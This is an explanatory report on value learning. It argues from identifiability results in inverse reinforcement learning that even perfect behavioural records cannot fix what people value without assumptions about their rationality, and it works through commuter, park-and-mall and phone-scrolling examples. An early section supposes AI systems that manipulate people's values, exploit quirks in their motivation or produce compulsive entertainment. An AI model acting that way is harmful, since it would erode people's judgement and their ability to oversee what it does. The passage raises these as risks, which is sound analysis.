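# Why records of human behaviour do not fix human values without assumptions about rationality

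## What a record of behaviour contains and what a value snapshot needs

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer states a goal as a numerical score and the system searches for behaviour that scores well. Economists use a similar method, revealed preference, which infers preferences from choices by assuming that people choose what they prefer. Both methods need a model of how wants lead to actions, because people forget things, misjudge odds and give in to habits they would rather not have. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call this relationship "incredibly complex" and doubt that any model of it will ever be free of error.

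The difficulty affects the practical idea of storing evidence of how people live now so that somebody can consult it later. A *behavioural record* is stored data on what people did, including what they said or wrote, in which situations and with which options. A *value snapshot* is a fixed record, made at one date, from which its makers intend later readers or machines to learn what people valued at that time. Anyone who stores a behavioural record hoping it will serve as a value snapshot is relying on a later reader to infer people's values from their behaviour.

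### Why anyone would want a value snapshot

A common plan for making AI serve people is to have it learn what they want and then help them get it. This works only to the extent that people's wants remain a sound guide while the AI is helping them. Human values formed in a fairly narrow range of conditions, and even an AI built with good intentions could push people outside that range.

Human judgments of value may have weak spots comparable to those of a trained image classifier, which can fail badly on pictures unlike those in its training data. An attacker who searches for failures can also construct pictures that the classifier gets wrong. An AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral judgments become more or less random. It could also produce entertainment far harder to stop using than today's video games and social media.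 Even an honest attempt to find out what someone likes best is a search over options, and a wide enough search may find one that exploits a quirk in their motivation. Similarly, a system asked for the best case for a moral view could generate an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

Deliberate manipulation makes matters worse. Someone who uses AI to shift other people's values can check whether the targets now profess the new values or act on them, and AI systems learn readily when success is this easy to measure. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. Cutting off outside contact would keep manipulators out, but it would also end the conversations through which people improve their views.

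One reason to doubt the parallel with classifiers is that people can notice when a situation is unfamiliar and stop to think. Explicit reasoning has let humans live in conditions very different from those in which they evolved. Gut feeling and reasoning also check each other. For example, revulsion at mass killing can lead people to reject a grand theory of society that calls for it. These checks plausibly stop much manipulation by other people. But they fail when gut feeling and reasoning err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, and the existence of cults suggests that human persuaders can already overcome them. It seems risky to assume that they would hold against a much more systematic search for weak points.

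If the worry is right, people's wishes could one day become a poor guide to what is good for them, and they could be unable to tell. A snapshot of their values from before the change would give them something to compare themselves with. Some differences might be damage, but people also change their minds for good reasons. A society that treated an old record as binding would give up whatever it had learned since.

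### Storage and interpretation

Collections of material from before generative AI already exist, though their makers had another kind of contamination in mind. In March 2023 the British software engineer John Graham-Cumming set up a website that points to text, images and video from before the surge in AI-generated content, which he dates to 2022. He named it after low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions and is used in sensitive radiation detectors because later steel carries traces of fallout. *Low-background Steel* (Graham-Cumming, 2025) lists sources including a copy of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT, the Arctic Code Vault (a store of open-source software) and Project Gutenberg (a free library of mostly older books). He presents these as uncontaminated content and makes no claim about values, but anyone who wanted a value snapshot would probably start with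 a collection like this.

Keeping such material intact is the easier part. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that detailed specifications of values could survive without loss for millions or even billions of years. The method is digital error correction, which in its simplest form means storing every bit several times and going by the majority. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Errors are not independent when an earthquake destroys a whole data centre, so the keepers also need copies in many places and must replace any they lose. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could destroy the record. Preserving it requires only someone to look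 after the copies, whereas Forethought's larger claims, about institutions that would keep acting on stored values for ages, assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

A record can survive intact but lack the detail needed to answer later questions. Forethought gives the example of the Bible. Writing carried its authors' influence across many centuries, but they did not record enough detail for anyone now to determine what they would have thought about moral dilemmas raised by new technologies. Forethought proposes storing a mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time questioning the people concerned about edge cases. Later generations could start up the stored mind and question it. It could also draw on a large body of data about those people to predict what they would have thought.

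Even then, somebody must decide how old goals apply to a changed world, and Forethought acknowledges that it can be hard to tell a corruption of the goals from a proper response to new information. If only behavioural data survive, with no mind to question, somebody must infer what people valued entirely from what they did, and error correction doesn't help with that inference.

### What an entry in the record looks like

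An ideal entry gives a person's situation, the options she had and the action she took. Few real sources have this form. Logs of a car's controls come close, since an engineer can record the car's position and every movement of the wheel. Website logs also come close, since they can record the page on the screen and the click that followed, but they cover only what people do online. They might show a student reading course notes night after night but not the exam she was studying for.

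Films and books are harder to use as records of behaviour, because they show only part of the situation and whoever uses them has to work out what counts as an action. Suppose a video shows a pilot who, by reflex, hits back at an attacker. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on the mental processes behind it. A program that labels the blow as a choice relies on an assumption about those processes before it infers any values. Novels and encyclopaedia articles record what people wrote, but usually show little of what else they considered writing.

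It also matters whether the data follow the same people through time. Suppose a candidate's support rises by two points between polls of different voters. Perhaps 2 per cent of voters came over to her, or 6 per cent came over while 4 per cent left. Long-term plans create the same problem, since two people who act differently today may be at different stages of the same plan.

More and better data would help with most of these faults. To examine what problems might remain without them, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) assumes that the observer has perfect knowledge of how the person behaves and of the environment she acts in. The rest of this report uses the paper's vocabulary, with small adjustments.

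### Behaviour, values and what connects them

A commuter goes to work each morning by bicycle or by bus. Her *policy* is the full rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A simple policy is "Cycle when it is dry, take the bus when it is wet". A situation can include past events, so a dry morning after a puncture can be a different situation from other dry mornings. An ordinary record of her behaviour contains only samples of her policy, whereas a perfect record would reveal all of it.

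The *transition law* gives the probability that an action taken in one situation leads to each possible next situation. For example, the eight o'clock bus might get her to her desk by nine on four mornings out of five and leave her stuck in traffic on the fifth.

Her *reward function* represents her values as numbers for how good each action is for her in each situation. In this example, cycling is worth 5 on a dry morning and 1 on a wet one, and the bus is worth 3 in any weather, with occasional traffic jams averaged in. Real values may not fit into numbers so neatly, but the simplification makes the observer's task easier by providing something definite to look for.

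The *planner* is everything that turns the reward function into the policy, including skill, biases and mistakes. Two commuters with identical reward functions will behave differently if one checks the forecast and the other always forgets to. Formally, a planner *p* is a function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π.

One planner turns up so often in the literature that it needs a name of its own. *Noisy rationality*, which Skalse and Abate list under the name Boltzmann rationality as one of the most common assumptions in the field, has people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of λ times its value, where value means the immediate reward plus whatever later rewards the action can be expected to lead to. Dividing the probabilities of two actions *a* and *b* and taking the logarithm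 gives

log [P(*a*) / P(*b*)] = λ × (value of *a* − value of *b*).

The number λ is the *choice precision*. At λ = 0 the commuter might as well toss a coin, and as λ grows she comes ever closer to always picking the better option. If each morning stands alone, value and reward coincide, and a choice precision of 1 gives this policy:

| Morning | Reward for cycling | Reward for the bus | Probability that she cycles |
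|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Wet | 1 | 3 | 12% |

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* form a *compatible pair* when together they produce exactly the observed policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. If a perfect record shows the commuter cycling on 88 per cent of dry mornings and 12 per cent of wet ones, the reward function in the table and a noisily rational planner with λ = 1 are a compatible pair. They would not be compatible if the record showed her taking the bus every morning.

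*Regret* measures how much worse a policy does, by a given reward function, than the best available policy:

regret of π under *R* = (value of the best policy under *R*) − (value of π under *R*).

The best policy under the numbers in the table is to cycle when it is dry and take the bus when it is wet. Someone who takes the bus every day gets 2 less reward than she could on each dry morning and loses nothing on wet ones, so if half the mornings are dry, her regret averages 1 a morning. The noisy commuter in the table does better, with a regret of about 0.24. These figures all depend on the reward function, so an observer who knew only that someone takes the bus every day could not tell whether her regret is above zero.

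### Predicting people, imitating them and judging on their behalf

Whether that gap matters depends on what the record is for. A bus company deciding how many seats to provide on a wet morning needs to predict what commuters will do, and for that it needs only their policy. The policy is also enough for a designer who wants an artificial commuter in a traffic simulation to imitate real ones. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) borrows from economics the distinction between "descriptive" models, which capture behaviour as it is, and "normative" models, which specify the best behaviour by some measure of what is good. An imitator is an obvious example of a descriptive model.

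A reward function can still be useful for prediction and imitation even if it is false. It is often much more compact than the policy it helps to generate, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer to learn one when a system has to cope with new environments. For imitation, Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred preferences need not match the person's actual intentions, so long as they improve the imitation. Similarly, a false explanation of why the commuter takes the bus would be good enough for prediction if it led to the right number of seats.

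Judging outcomes on people's behalf requires knowing why they made their choices. Suppose a town council must choose between a better bus service and a cycle path, and has only the commuter's record to go by. The council needs to know whether she took the bus because she liked it or because she never got round to mending her bicycle. Repeating her choices would repeat her mistakes, and she may never have had a cycle path to choose. Skalse and Abate call this kind of task preference elicitation, and regard a match between the inferred and actual preferences as centrally important to it. Armstrong and Mindermann give a related reason for wanting the reward function, which is that a machine meant to outperform people cannot simply copy them.

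A value snapshot should help its readers judge, for example, whether a later generation that spends its days in an irresistible game has got what earlier people wanted or lost it. A record of behaviour could show how many hours earlier people played. Someone could use it to extend the trend or to play for the same number of hours, but not to learn whether the playing was good for anyone. Readers might also ask about choices that nobody in the record ever faced. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient, would it be acceptable to switch the game off? Would it make a difference to save the creatures first, with no intention of ever running them again?

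Suppose the record contains no errors, covers every situation, and comes with the transition law. Armstrong and Mindermann start their theorem from this position, in which the observer can already predict everything the person does and would learn nothing more by watching her. Would such a record settle what she valued?

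## What stays undetermined when people are assumed to choose rationally

A perfect record of the commuter's choices would not settle what she values, even if the observer also knew her planner, the way she turns values into choices. Suppose the observer is certain that she always picks the best option, or that she is noisily rational with a choice precision of exactly 1. Many reward functions would still fit the record equally well. Her reward function is therefore *not identified*, meaning that different answers predict the same data, so collecting more of those data cannot decide between them. The problem gets much worse when the planner is unknown too, but researchers understand this milder version well enough to know how large it is and what extra information would remove it.

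### When people always pick the best option

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because whatever a person does is optimal if none of her actions affects her reward.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* unidentifiability covers the zero reward and changes of units. Adding 10 to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves the best policy the same in every possible world. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations therefore describe the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh consider this kind superficial, and for one person's choices it is. But a council adding up several commuters'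 rewards would have to decide how many of one person's units equal one of another's, and it could not learn this from their choices.

No experiment can rule out the zero reward, because a person who cares about nothing could behave like anybody. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it finds the reward function of everyone who cares about something, whatever answer it returns for a person who cares about nothing.

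*Experimental* unidentifiability arises when two reward functions differ but make the same behaviour optimal in the environment where the observer watched. Take a perfectly rational commuter who cycles whenever it is dry and takes the bus whenever it is wet. She may prefer cycling by 2 units of reward on dry mornings and the bus by 2 on wet ones, or she may prefer cycling by 200 and the bus by 2. An observer could not tell which from any number of ordinary mornings. If half of all mornings were dry and she had to choose one way of travelling for the whole year, she would be indifferent in the first case and would cycle in the second.

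### When people choose noisily

Noise in people's choices helps the observer, because how often someone picks the worse option shows how much worse it is. A commuter who cycles on 88 per cent of dry mornings has log-odds of 2 in favour of cycling, so if her choice precision is 1, the reward for cycling must be 2 higher than the reward for not cycling. A reward of zero for every option no longer fits, because under it she would cycle on only half of those mornings.

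Economists have used the same formula for decades in what they call dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have arrived at very similar mathematics. In both, the value of an action has the form

value of *a* in *s* = *R*(*s*, *a*) + δ·E[*V*(*s*′)].

Here *s* is the present situation, *s*′ is the next one, *V*(*s*′) is how good it is to be in *s*′, and E is the average over the situations that might follow. The *discount factor* δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to a reward one step later. Choices reveal only differences in value between actions available in the same situation. They don't show how much of a difference comes from present reward and how much from future prospects, or how good the situation is as a whole.

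Rawat and Rust count what the observer would need to find. With |*S*| situations and |*A*| actions, the unknowns come to

1 + |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) + |*S*|²|*A*|,

for the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what follows from each action. The policy supplies only |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one. For a commuter with two situations and two actions, that makes 11 unknowns against 2 observed numbers. A different tally, which includes all four rewards but only the four beliefs that can vary independently, gives nine unknowns. That is still far more than two.

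Knowing the discount factor, the choice precision and the transition law helps an observer a great deal, but it still doesn't determine the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that *n* situations and *k* actions make *n* × *k* rewards, while the policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) numbers, which leaves one free number for each situation. They also prove that the observer can choose any values for how good it is to be in each situation, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy.

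If the observer picks zero for every situation, and the choice precision is 1, the result is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*).

One estimate of the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This estimate fits any noisy policy perfectly because it is just the policy written in another form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that fitting rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly.

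For the commuter, whose mornings each stand alone, the estimate compares with her true rewards as follows.

| Morning | True reward, cycling | True reward, bus | Estimate, cycling | Estimate, bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 | 3 | −0.13 | −2.13 |
| Wet | 1 | 3 | −2.13 | −0.13 |

The estimate gets the difference of 2 right on both kinds of morning, but it gives wet and dry mornings the same value for her, when her usual choice is actually worth 5 on dry mornings and 3 on wet ones. Anyone who relied on the estimate would see no reason for her to move to a drier town.

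Even the noise has more than one rational explanation. On the 12 per cent of dry mornings when she takes the bus, she may have a reason the observer cannot see, such as a sore knee. Or she may like variety and mix her choices on purpose. Economists usually assume hidden reasons, while much of the machine learning literature assumes a taste for variety. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that with matching assumptions the two accounts predict the same behaviour, so no record of her choices can show which is true. If she had a sore knee on those mornings, the bus was the right choice, and the regret of 0.24 a morning in the earlier example disappears.

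### Moving reward from one step to another

Ng and colleagues (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had already described a way of changing rewards without changing behaviour. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each situation, and replace the reward function *R* with

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + δ·E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*).

Researchers call this *potential shaping*. It gives someone a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back when she leaves. Over a whole journey these changes cancel, except for the amount for the starting point, which is the same whatever she does. The estimate log π is a shaped version of the true rewards, with *h* equal to how good each situation really is. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the world, only shaping and rescaling the rewards are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

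*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity with someone who moves from one place to another, who may like the second or dislike the first. To see when this matters, suppose someone at home can walk to a park or drive to a shopping mall, after which the trip ends. Walking to the park has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. She does not discount the future, so δ = 1. Let *h* = 5 for the mall and 0 everywhere else.

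| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from home to the park | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the park, ending the trip | 0 | 0 |
| Drive from home to the mall | 0 | 5 |
| Leave the mall, ending the trip | 0 | −5 |
| **Whole trip on foot** | **1** | **1** |
| **Whole trip by car** | **0** | **0** |

In both columns, walking totals 1 and driving totals 0. The columns could describe two people, one who is indifferent to driving and one who loves the drive but hates getting out of the mall's car park. As long as every drive goes through the mall, both people behave identically.

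Then the council opens a new road that lets a drive end without the mall stage. The original rewards still favour walking by 1 to 0, but the shaped rewards now favour driving by 5 to 1. An observer who had inferred the wrong column from a perfect record of choices in the old town would mispredict choices in the new one, and could not have detected the error from the quality of the fit.

Something similar happens with machines. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant". One system learned to imitate a good walker and failed completely when the experimenters disabled two legs. Another learned a reward function designed to carry over to new conditions, and the ant developed a new crawling gait using it.

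This is probably the most troubling part of the result for a value snapshot, because actions will have different consequences in its readers' world. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that patterns in people's behaviour change when governments change the rules, because people were responding to the old rules. Finding a reward function that fits the old behaviour is therefore not enough to predict what people will do under new rules.

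### Questions that a record can still answer

Some conclusions are the same under every reward function that fits the record. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for a noisily rational person, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under all of these reward functions, provided both policies start from the same situation and the transition law and discount factor stay fixed. Regret is a difference of this kind, so if the assumption of noisy rationality is right, a record can show how much someone lost, in the environment where she acted, by not always taking the best option.

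A record can also support predictions about some changes that nobody in it experienced. Suppose the council leaves the roads alone but gives everyone who drives a voucher worth 2. With the original rewards, driving now brings 2 and walking brings 1. With the shaped rewards, driving brings 5 + 2 − 5 = 2 and walking again brings 1. Adding a known amount to the reward for an action has the same effect on every shaped version, so the observer can predict, without knowing which version is true, that she will usually drive.

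Economists care about such questions because they often advise on policies without a precedent. Rawat and Rust mention Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied too little for anyone to learn from past changes. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other taxes. They concluded in 2022 that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

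Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out in 2021 which of these what-if questions have a single answer even though the rewards are not uniquely determined. Rawat and Rust quote their verdict as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism". *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) starts from a given question and looks for the set of assumptions in which small errors would change the answer least. That is sensible for an economist who has been asked about a tax, but the makers of a value snapshot don't know what their readers will ask. At least some of the questions are likely to concern new transition laws or the rewards themselves, where the choice of reward function matters.

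### Beliefs and patience

So far the observer has known what people expected to happen. But people act on their own beliefs, which can be hard to separate from their values. Suppose the commuter would give up something worth at most 1 to her for a taxi voucher that is valid only if it rains tomorrow. She may think the probability of rain is 0.5 and value the ride at 2, or think it is 0.25 and value the ride at 4. Either way, the voucher is worth 1 to her, since 0.5 × 2 = 0.25 × 4 = 1.

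Offering her a second voucher, valid only if it stays dry, does not determine how likely she thinks rain is. Suppose she would give up 1 for that voucher as well. If a taxi ride were worth the same to her in any weather, the observer could conclude that she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. But a ride is probably worth more in the rain. She could think rain has a probability of one quarter, value the ride at 4 in the rain and 1.33 in the dry, and still give up 1 for each voucher.

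One solution is to assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied how top professionals choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. In the game-theoretic equilibrium they tested, the server mixes these directions and every serving strategy gives the same chance of winning the game. But for most elite servers, they calculated a different strategy that would significantly raise the chance of winning.

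Rust also co-wrote the tennis study, and his survey with Rawat explains how the study infers what servers believe about the effect of each serve direction. The study assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, and it restricts the form that the beliefs can take. A known reward is about as plausible in professional tennis as anywhere, but a server who enjoyed hitting aces or was protecting a sore shoulder would appear to have mistaken beliefs about how to win.

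Economists more often assume the beliefs and infer the rewards. Under *rational expectations*, people's beliefs match the true transition law, which the observer can estimate from what happened. Suppose a punctual bus is worth 4 to the commuter and a late one −1. Four buses in five are punctual, so the bus is worth 3 on average. If she wrongly believes that half the buses are late, she values the bus at only 1.5 and cycles in the rain more often. An observer who assumes that she knows the true odds will infer that her reward for cycling in the rain is 2.5, when it is really 1. The council might then build her a cycle path, although she only needed accurate information about the buses.

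Readers of a value snapshot want to learn the rewards, so they cannot assume them as the tennis study does. The natural substitute is to assume rational expectations, but that is least believable for things people had little experience with, which probably include many of the technologies that later readers will ask about.

Patience creates a similar difficulty. Suppose a student would give up at most an evening worth 4 to her for a good mark next term. Her discount factor could be 0.5 and the mark worth 8, or 0.8 and the mark worth 5. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers often simply assume a discount factor, but Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 how to identify it under rational expectations, given certain restrictions on the rewards. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses restrictions on rewards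 to recover both the discount factor and the rewards.

The student's case shows how a restriction can help. Suppose the mark is worth the same to her whenever it arrives, and the university postpones it by another term. She would then give up only 2 for it if her discount factor is 0.5, but 3.2 if it is 0.8. The observer can therefore infer her discount factor from her reaction to the delay, but only by assuming that the delay did not change what the mark was worth to her.

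### What would settle the rewards

If the beliefs and the discount factor are known, one number for each situation is still undetermined. An observer can fix these numbers by knowing the true reward for one action in each situation, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor action. Knowing these |*S*| rewards leaves |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) unknown, exactly as many as the policy can determine. In the example of the park and the mall, an observer who knows that leaving the mall is worth 0 can discard the shaped rewards, which put it at −5.

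Economists often use inaction or an outside option as the anchor and set its reward to zero. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction online, in which Lee and colleagues (2026) set the reward to zero once a reader stopped. The assumption is convenient, but what people do after they stop reading presumably differs between readers and may be very valuable to some of them. If the anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.

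*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the idea beyond single actions. For example, the observer could fix the average reward in each situation using separate data on outcomes, such as records of how patients fared under standard care. Outcome data can fix this average where more behavioural data cannot, provided that someone can say how good each outcome was.

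Another assumption is that rewards depend only on the situation, not on the action. Fu and colleagues proved that their method, which was used for the crawling ant, recovers such rewards up to a constant if the same action in the same situation also always has the same outcome. Rawat and Rust object that these conditions rarely hold in economics, where the choice itself usually carries a cost or a benefit. The commuter, for example, cares how she gets to work as well as whether she arrives.

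Instead of assuming more, an observer can watch the same person in more than one environment. A single observation of the walker after the new road opens would be informative, since she will usually walk if her rewards are those in one column of the table and usually drive if they are those in the other. Cao and colleagues prove that rewards are identified up to a constant if the observer sees policies for the same rewards under two sufficiently different transition laws. Seeing policies under two different discount factors can also identify them. Someone who discounted the next step by half would value the drive in the shaped column at 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and would prefer it to the walk, whereas with the original rewards she would still prefer to walk.

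"Sufficiently different" can be defined precisely in terms of shaping. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two worlds are too similar if some non-trivial shaping in the first changes the rewards in exactly the same way as some shaping in the second. If the council only moved the park, the bonus for reaching the mall and the penalty for leaving it would cancel just as before, and watching the walker again would reveal nothing new about them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) studies the same condition for two people who share a reward function but live in different worlds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains more generally why combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

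Amin and Singh go further and let the observer design the worlds, as a psychologist might rearrange a maze for a mouse. If the observer can impose any transition law on a fixed set of situations and actions, a few experiments eliminate experimental unidentifiability. They show that when only certain worlds are available, always trying the most informative one next comes close to the best possible procedure.

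Readers of an old record cannot change the environment it describes, so they would have to rely on changes that happened to occur during the recording, such as a new road, a strike or the arrival of smartphones. All these methods also assume that the reward function stayed the same across environments. That seems reasonable for a new road but less so for smartphones, which may have changed what people wanted as well as what they could do. Shehab and colleagues allow rewards to change over time, but this adds so much ambiguity that they need a further assumption to get an answer. One of their methods picks the rewards that change as few times as the behaviour permits. If people's values had drifted a little every year, the method could show long periods of stability with a few sudden breaks.

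## Why any values can be paired with any behaviour

If an observer knows that a person chooses rationally, her behaviour rules out most reward functions, though many remain. It rules out none if the observer knows nothing about her planner, the process that turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second result in one line, and nobody disputes the proof. How much the result matters is harder to settle, because the proof allows some very strange planners.

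### The theorem and its proof

The observer again has a perfect record of the person's behaviour and knows the transition law. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy assigns one action to each situation, and a planner is any function from reward functions to policies. In an informal post about the same result, Armstrong even lets the observer study the wiring of the person's brain, but only to learn the policy.

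The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

The proof uses a planner that returns the observed behaviour π whatever reward function it receives. For someone who looks at her phone every night until two, this planner returns that behaviour even if she loves sleep and hates her phone.

The second half of the theorem starts with the planner instead of the reward function. If the planner can produce the observed policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. An observer can therefore start from almost any theory of how people decide and find values that would produce the observed behaviour under that theory.

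Suppose there are only two reward functions, one that favours scrolling and one that favours sleep, and only two policies, always scroll and always sleep. That allows four planners: do what you prefer, do the opposite, always scroll, and always sleep. Pairing each planner with each reward function gives eight pairs. If she always scrolls, four of the eight fit her behaviour, and in two of those four she prefers sleep. An observer who began by treating all eight pairs as equally likely would learn something about her planner, but would still think she was equally likely to prefer scrolling or sleep.

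In general, the probability of the behaviour given the values is

P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*),

where the sum runs over all planners. The observer cannot calculate it without P(*p*), the probability of each planner before any behaviour comes in. Someone who gives 90 per cent to "do what you prefer" and 10 per cent to "do the opposite" will conclude from the scrolling that she prefers it with probability 90 per cent. That figure is the observer's own starting assumption about planners.

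### Three pairs that fit any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of planner and reward that fit anyone's behaviour, which they call degenerate. In one, an *indifferent planner* returns the observed policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero for everything, so the person acts as she does even though nothing matters to her.

Another pairing uses a *greedy planner*, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It pairs this planner with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so on this account she wants only to do exactly what she is doing.

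The last pair negates both the planner and the reward of the greedy pair. The planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, but under this pair she always takes the worst available action.

Her regret is zero in the first two pairs, and in the third she loses 1 at every step. A helper who believed in the indifferent planner would have no reason to do anything for her. One who believed in the greedy planner would protect every detail of her present behaviour, and one who believed in the negative of the greedy planner would try to stop all of it. The three pairs are also very short to describe, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the simplest explanation is the right one.

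Even a full and sensible psychological account of a person's values and biases would have this problem. Reversing both the values and the planner would give a second account that predicts the person's behaviour exactly as well but reverses every judgement about what is good for them.

### A hundred nights with a phone

A phone's log shows that at eleven o'clock, its owner scrolled on 70 of 100 nights and went to sleep on the other 30. If her probability of scrolling is exactly 70 per cent, her log-odds of scrolling are ln(7/3) = 0.847. Here are five pairs that produce this number.

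- **Taste.** She is noisily rational with a choice precision of λ = 1, and scrolling is worth 0.847 more to her than sleep.
- **Present bias.** People with *present bias* give delayed outcomes too little weight at the moment of choice, shrinking them by a factor κ below 1. Scrolling is worth 1 to her now, sleep is worth 1.2 tomorrow, and κ = 0.7, so at eleven o'clock sleep feels like 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. With λ = 5.3, the log-odds are 5.3 × (1 − 0.84) ≈ 0.85.
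- **False belief.** The rewards and the choice precision are the same as with present bias, but she gives tomorrow its full weight. She wrongly thinks that an early night leaves her rested only seven times in ten, when it always does. She therefore expects 0.84 from sleep, and the sum comes out the same.
- **Reversal.** Sleep is worth 0.847 more to her than scrolling, but λ = −1, so she picks the worse option more often. The log-odds are −1 × (−0.847) = 0.847.
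- **Habit.** She scrolls on 70 per cent of nights whatever the rewards, and she has no values at all.

| Reading | Better option for her | Nights on which she picks the worse one | What a helper might offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Scrolling | 30 | More time with the phone |
| Present bias | Sleep | 70 | A phone that locks at eleven |
| False belief | Sleep | 70 | Accurate information about sleep |
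| Reversal | Sleep | 70 | Somebody else to decide for her |
| Habit | Neither | 0 | Nothing |

Three of the five readings favour sleep, but that is no evidence for it, because anyone could invent more readings on either side.

A longer log would give a more precise estimate of how often she scrolls. With a hundred nights, her true rate could easily lie anywhere between about 61 and 79 per cent. A million nights would fix it to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The numbers in the five readings would then have to be adjusted slightly, but all five would still fit the log equally well.

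Armstrong and Mindermann state their theorem for deterministic policies, under which a person always does the same thing in the same situation, but the woman with the phone sometimes scrolls and sometimes sleeps. They explain in a footnote that they chose this setting only for convenience. It can cover behaviour that depends on the past if the situation includes the person's whole history, and they note that it can also imitate random behaviour. For example, the situation could include the roll of a ten-sided die, with the woman scrolling on 1 to 7 and sleeping on 8, 9 or 10. The one-line proof also works without the die, because a planner can return "scroll with probability 0.7" for every reward function. The die is necessary only for the greedy planner, which never randomises its choices.

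### More conditions and more people

An observer who knew that the walker was rational could use a new road to learn whether she really loved the drive to the mall, because her planner was fixed and only the world changed. If her planner is unknown, the new road only adds more situations in which she acts. Her behaviour in the old town and the new one forms a single longer policy, and the theorem applies to it as it did to the shorter one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability to the two that Amin and Singh described, and warn that watching someone perform many tasks need not remove it.

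The reversal reading, in which the phone's owner chooses badly, can also explain experiments that seem to reveal what she wants. Suppose a researcher pays her £10 for each early night and she starts sleeping more. If the reversal covers money, she would rather not have the £10, and she takes it because she chooses badly about money too.

A better experiment lets her decide at breakfast whether the phone will lock that night. Both outcomes are then in the future, so present bias shrinks both, and she compares 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for scrolling with 0.84 for sleep. With λ = 5.3, she would lock the phone on about 68 per cent of mornings. If she instead has a false belief or simply prefers scrolling, deciding at breakfast makes no difference, and she locks it on only 30 per cent. The experiment therefore separates present bias from two of the rival explanations, provided that her rewards stay the same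 from breakfast to bedtime. Without that assumption, an observer could say that she enjoys feeling disciplined in the morning and enjoys her phone at night, and chooses correctly both times.

Comparing people doesn't get around the theorem either. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, notes that it still holds for the policies of all humans taken together. Even if everyone shares a planner, the differences between people don't reveal what it is. Suppose Ann mostly scrolls and Ben mostly sleeps. Ann may prefer scrolling and Ben sleep, with both doing what they prefer, or Ann may prefer sleep and Ben scrolling, with both doing the opposite. Assuming a shared planner rules out only that they have exactly the same values. More generally, an observer can give any reward functions to any number of people and still find one planner that fits them all, as long as people who behave differently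 get different reward functions.

### Records from before and after a change

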